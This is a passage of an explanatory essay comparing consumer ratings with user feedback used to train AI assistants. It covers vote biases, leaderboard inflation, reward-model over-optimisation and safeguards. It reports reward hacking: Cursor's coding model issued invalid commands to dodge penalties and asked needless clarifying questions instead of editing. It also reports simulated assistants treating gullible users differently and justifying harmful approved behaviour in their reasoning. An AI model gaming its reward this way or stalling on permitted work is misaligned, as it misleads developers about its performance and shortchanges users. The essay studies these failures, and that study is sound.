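score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted it

and gave −1 to answers with a negative total. The reward model then learned to prefer the higher-scoring of two answers to the same question. Rounding removes some differences that are probably due to chance, since answers with 7 and 10 upvotes both score 3. It does nothing about age. An accepted answer with 300 upvotes that no longer works scores 9, while a correct new answer with 20 upvotes scores 4, so the reward model learns to prefer the obsolete one.

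In 2022, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford built a dataset from Reddit that corrected for one bias in community votes. Early comments get more readers and therefore more votes, so the researchers counted one comment as better than another only if it had a higher score despite being posted later. This removes the advantage of posting early, but votes still don't reflect faults that voters can't see.

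Askell and her colleagues trained on the forum votes first and then on people's comparisons of assistants' replies. The second stage could correct errors from the first, but only those that the people comparing replies could recognise. They would probably have overlooked a missing certificate check, as Stack Overflow's voters did.

Crowd votes also influence training through public rankings. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who ask a question, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Hiding the names removes the effect of brand reputation that de Langhe and his co-authors suspected in Amazon ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argued that the ranking was still distorted. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose which results to publish.

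Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if nobody cheats. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error of about 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after release would gradually correct this, but the inflated score would already have appeared in the launch publicity.

Singh and her colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Companies with more data can train on more of the questions Arena visitors ask and the replies they like. In the researchers' experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test built from Arena questions from 23.5% to 49.9%. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies, and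 the Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

The operators had already responded to a different criticism, that voters favour long and heavily formatted replies. Since 2024 they have offered a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting, much as Bondi and colleagues adjusted film ratings for strict viewers. A program can count words and headings, but adjusting for factual errors would require someone to check the replies.

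## Where consumer ratings and assistant feedback differ

A shopper who rates a kettle sees the average so far and changes it for the next shopper. Only the developer sees a user's thumbs-up on an assistant's reply, so herding can't distort thumbs data.

Pity should also inflate assistant feedback less than consumer ratings. Employers in the online labour market scored freelancers more generously once the scores appeared on the freelancers' profiles, but a thumbs-down doesn't lose an assistant any work. The few published counts suggest that people do criticise assistants freely. Users of the larger version of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 liked 4.0% of its replies and disliked about 3.0%, according to *BlenderBot 3* (2022). About 57% of their ratings were therefore positive, whereas 85% of the labour market's contracts earned five stars in 2016. The chatbot may have been worse at its job than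 the freelancers, so the comparison shows only that users were willing to mark it down.

Politeness becomes a problem again when developers train models on what users write. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained very small models each night on their own work from the day before. A second program used simulated shoppers' reactions to label which attempts had succeeded. An early version of it classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. The next version labeled 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, and three of the five models trained on its labels collapsed after learning from such mistakes on the first night. A third version, which first checked whether the shopper had given a clear verdict, cut the share to 1.0%.

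Kongsilp designed these shoppers, so the figures don't show how often real users thank an assistant for a failure. Software developers seem to be blunter. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) used an AI model to classify 372 Google developers' messages to a coding assistant, and about 7% were negative and 1% positive.

Paid fake ratings should also be less of a problem. Sellers buy reviews to persuade shoppers, but shoppers don't see the ratings users give an assistant's replies, and a developer has no reason to buy ratings for its own training data. Outsiders might still submit fake ratings to change what an assistant recommends. If an assistant received millions of ratings a week but only 50 on replies about humidifiers, a humidifier seller who added 200 fake ones would supply 80% of the ratings on that subject.

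Assistant feedback also has the disadvantage that one company makes the product, collects the ratings and decides how to use them. De Langhe's team could compare Amazon's stars with laboratory tests because Amazon publishes the stars. Researchers outside an AI company usually can't see its thumbs data, so they can't repeat that check. Williams and colleagues point out that user feedback costs the company nothing and that training for satisfaction or engagement suits its commercial interests.

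### Who rates, and what they rate

Very few users rate an assistant's replies. In nine weeks, the Google developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and about 2% of conversations. BlenderBot 3's users rated about 7% of replies, perhaps because people trying out a new chatbot are more willing to give feedback than people in the middle of a task.

A large company still gets plenty of data. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 figure of over 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. If each user sent one message a week and rated 0.6% of replies, as Google's developers did, OpenAI would receive about 4.8 million ratings a week. With that many ratings, random error is small, but selection bias remains. Suppose 80% of replies satisfy the user, and users rate 0.4% of the replies that satisfy them and 1.4% of those that don't. The overall rating rate would still be 0.6%, but only 53% of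 the ratings would be positive.

Companies can also describe feedback figures loosely. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023) reports that, after the first week of its AI-powered Bing search, Microsoft announced that "71% of you" had given the answers a thumbs-up, although the figure can only cover people who rated an answer.

The mix of raters also changes over time. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that the share with potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. One possible explanation they give is that newer models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people complain about those mistakes and other kinds of conversation make up more of the ratings.

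Assistant feedback avoids one source of selection bias that affects product ratings. A kettle's ratings come only from people who chose and paid for that model, whereas an assistant's user normally gets one reply, without choosing it from alternatives or paying for it separately. But users do choose their questions. If people who ask for a birthday poem are easier to please than people who ask about tax, a reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual replies may learn to favour whatever poems have in common.

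Expectations should affect ratings of assistants as much as they affect ratings of products. Users judge a reply without seeing the alternatives, as workers did in the zero-counting experiment. As assistants improve, users probably expect more, so a reply that earned a thumbs-up in 2024 might not earn one now. Rising expectations would lower ratings over time, whereas pity raised them in the labour market. No study described here has tested this on assistants.

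A kettle's average may combine hundreds of ratings of the same product, but an assistant's reply usually gets a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or no rating at all. The reward model makes up for this by pooling ratings of similar replies, which cancels random errors but not errors that many users share, such as trusting a confident tone.

A manufacturer sells the same kettle to every buyer, so it can't give a worse one only to people who won't notice. An assistant writes each reply for one user and can learn to treat gullible users differently, as happened in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

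### Faults that users cannot see

Users can't judge the quality of many assistant replies, just as car seat owners can't judge crash safety. Kongsilp tested this by having AI models work in customer service for an airline and a shop. Another AI model played the customers, who saw the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had really cancelled a flight or used the right payment method. One customer called the result perfect after the agent had failed to cancel their flights.

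The program classified customers' reactions correctly, yet only about 20% of the conversations it selected had succeeded. After 30 days of training on those conversations, the larger of the two model sizes completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Models of the same size trained only on successful conversations also got worse, completing 13%. With three models in each group, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence that customers approved of failures than it does of the harm from training on them.

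Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues looked for rated conversations in which harm seemed to have already happened. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when they had adopted a false belief because of the assistant. They did so much less often than average when they had acted against their own values on the assistant's words or judgement, and these conversations often included expressions of regret. So users marked down harm they had noticed.

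### How much quality selection gains

The largest difference between consumer ratings and assistant feedback is the strength of selection. A shopper might use ratings to choose among ten kettles, while training uses predicted ratings to choose among a vast number of possible replies and then repeats the process with the changed model.

If ratings and quality follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r, an item rated one standard deviation above average is, on average, r standard deviations above average in quality. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Picking the best of ten items by quality therefore gains an average of 1.54 standard deviations of quality, while picking the highest-rated item gains 1.54r, or 0.28 with the Amazon correlation of 0.18.

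| Number of items | Picked by quality | Picked by rating, r = 0.18 | Picked by rating, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.69 | 1.93 |

If ratings correlate with quality at r = 0.18, picking the highest-rated of 10,000 items raises quality less than half as much as picking the best of ten by quality itself. The chosen item's rating is still 3.85 standard deviations above average, so a developer who looked only at ratings would see a large improvement.

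The 0.18 correlation comes from vacuum cleaners, smoke alarms and similar products. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for assistants, but it could be higher. Paid workers who reviewed replies rated by BlenderBot 3 users agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. If they reviewed equal numbers of each, this implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the users' ratings and the workers' judgments. That may overstate how well users' ratings track the quality of assistants' replies, because the workers probably missed many of the same hidden faults as the users, and the replies came from a 2022 chatbot whose mistakes were often obvious. The correlation must also vary by subject. Users can see whether a program runs, but they may prefer the worse of two replies about a quarrel with a friend.

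By this formula, more selection always helps, although each increase helps less, as long as the relation between ratings and quality stays the same. The ten kettles exist before anyone rates them, and choosing one doesn't change the others. But training produces replies that the original model would rarely have written, including some that earn approval without being any better.

### How over-optimisation reverses the gains

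In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as selection gets stronger. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold score. They trained smaller reward models on those scores, then optimized an assistant to score well on the smaller models. They did this with best-of-n, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the assistant itself.

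The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores continued to rise. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the assistant's replies have moved from the original model's. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constant α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β how fast the gains disappear. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers fitted the curve to results with up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

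Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d(α − β log d), which falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. In both cases, the developer cannot tell from the training score that the peak has passed.

Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall. If a reward model's score were the gold score plus such noise, the rule behind the table would apply, and the gold score would always rise with the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different form or the smaller models make systematic errors that optimisation exploits.

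The gold score reflects what raters prefer, not whether a reply is correct. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore has two gaps, one between the reward model and users' approval and another between users' approval and quality. The experiment measured only the first. More data can narrow that gap, but it won't narrow the second if the ratings come from people who can't spot a missing certificate check.

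Some newer methods train an assistant directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too. That study measured quality using GPT-4's judgements, so it also compares one model's judgements with another's.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how the gains depend on the amount of feedback. In their theory, which treats optimisation as picking among random draws with the help of noisy comparisons, the gain grows in proportion to

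√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is how far the developer lets the assistant move from the original, measured as d². Ten reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons fitted the √(log M) part closely, although for the smallest models a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

The formula implies that feedback has sharply diminishing returns. A 500-fold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The formula also suggests optimising further as feedback grows, with K increasing in line with log M. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so a developer with twice as much feedback can justify choosing among about twice as many replies.

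A good correlation at the start doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained programs on flawed rewards in several simulated tasks and found that they did badly on the true goal even when the flawed and true rewards were clearly positively correlated. The correlation was also lower after training than early on. So the 0.18 figure, even if it were right for an assistant today, would not describe the same assistant after training on thumbs ratings.

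### Safeguards that shoppers don't have

Shoppers have to take ratings as they are, but the developer of an AI assistant controls how it collects and uses them. It can ask a random sample of users for ratings instead of waiting for volunteers, though not everyone asked will answer. It can also show each user one of two replies at random, or both side by side. Random assignment prevents easily pleased users from seeing one kind of reply more often than other users do, just as it kept able students from concentrating in popular professors' classes at the Air Force Academy.

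Developers can also filter feedback. Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and ignoring unclear reactions. But the program that waited for clear verdicts selected only about 2 lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for models trained on every true success. Four of its five models did nearly as well as the latter for two weeks but had lost most of their gains by day 60. Kongsilp doesn't know whether the shortage of lessons was the cause. A company with millions of ratings a week could discard most of them and still have enough to train on.

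Developers can use account histories to adjust for strict and lenient raters, as Bondi and colleagues did for films, or to reward replies that please people who usually disagree with each other, a method called bridging. They can also combine thumbs with other signals. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* lists studies that used written comments, follow-up messages and the length of users' responses. The GPT-4o episode shows that how developers weight the signals matters as much as which ones they choose.

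Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has gone further than most in using live signals. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' reactions into rewards for its coding model and releases a new version as often as every five hours, testing each one first. In A/B tests, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether users keep an edit is closer to an outcome than a thumbs-up is, because they have had to work with the code.

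Jackson and colleagues also report two ways the model exploited the reward during training. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to avoid penalties by issuing them on tasks it would probably fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers fixed both problems and argue that live training exposes such tricks because real users are less forgiving than a simulated test.

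That argument is convincing for faults users notice, such as an assistant that stops editing, but weaker for security holes, because insecure code can survive in a program for years. Part of the reward also came from edits, so the rise in surviving edits isn't fully independent of what the training rewarded. The figures are the company's own.

Other evidence suggests that a carefully built reward model need not amplify users' approval of harmful replies. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over a user's judgement, then used one of Anthropic's reward models to select the highest-scoring replies, a method called best-of-n. Selecting from more replies barely changed the share of harmful ones chosen, even though users' raw thumbs ratings favoured conversations of this kind. But best-of-n only selects among replies the assistant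 already writes, so the result doesn't show what longer training against the same reward model would do.

Developers can also compare each new version with the one it replaces. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as doing worse on the true goal than the starting behaviour did. In one example, a program rewarded for cars' average speed, which normally goes with short commutes, did worse than typical human drivers. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) proposes training for the worst case among the rewards that fit an assumed correlation. This method gave better worst-case results than an earlier one in several test environments. To use it, a developer would need to know roughly how well approval tracks quality.

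A developer can measure accuracy by having specialists check replies at several points in training, and can stop when accuracy no longer rises along with predicted approval. This would locate the peak in accuracy, which the reward signal doesn't show. The cost is modest for a large company. Checking 4,000 replies from each of two versions would give about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 12%.

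Random checks are much less useful for rare harms. Severe cases of Claude confirming false beliefs made up about 1 in 1,300 conversations, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain none 47% of the time. Developers need a program that searches for such cases, though it may miss some. Reading the assistant's reasoning may not help either. Williams and colleagues found that after training on simulated thumbs ratings, their models' written reasoning often justified the harmful behaviour that had earned approval.
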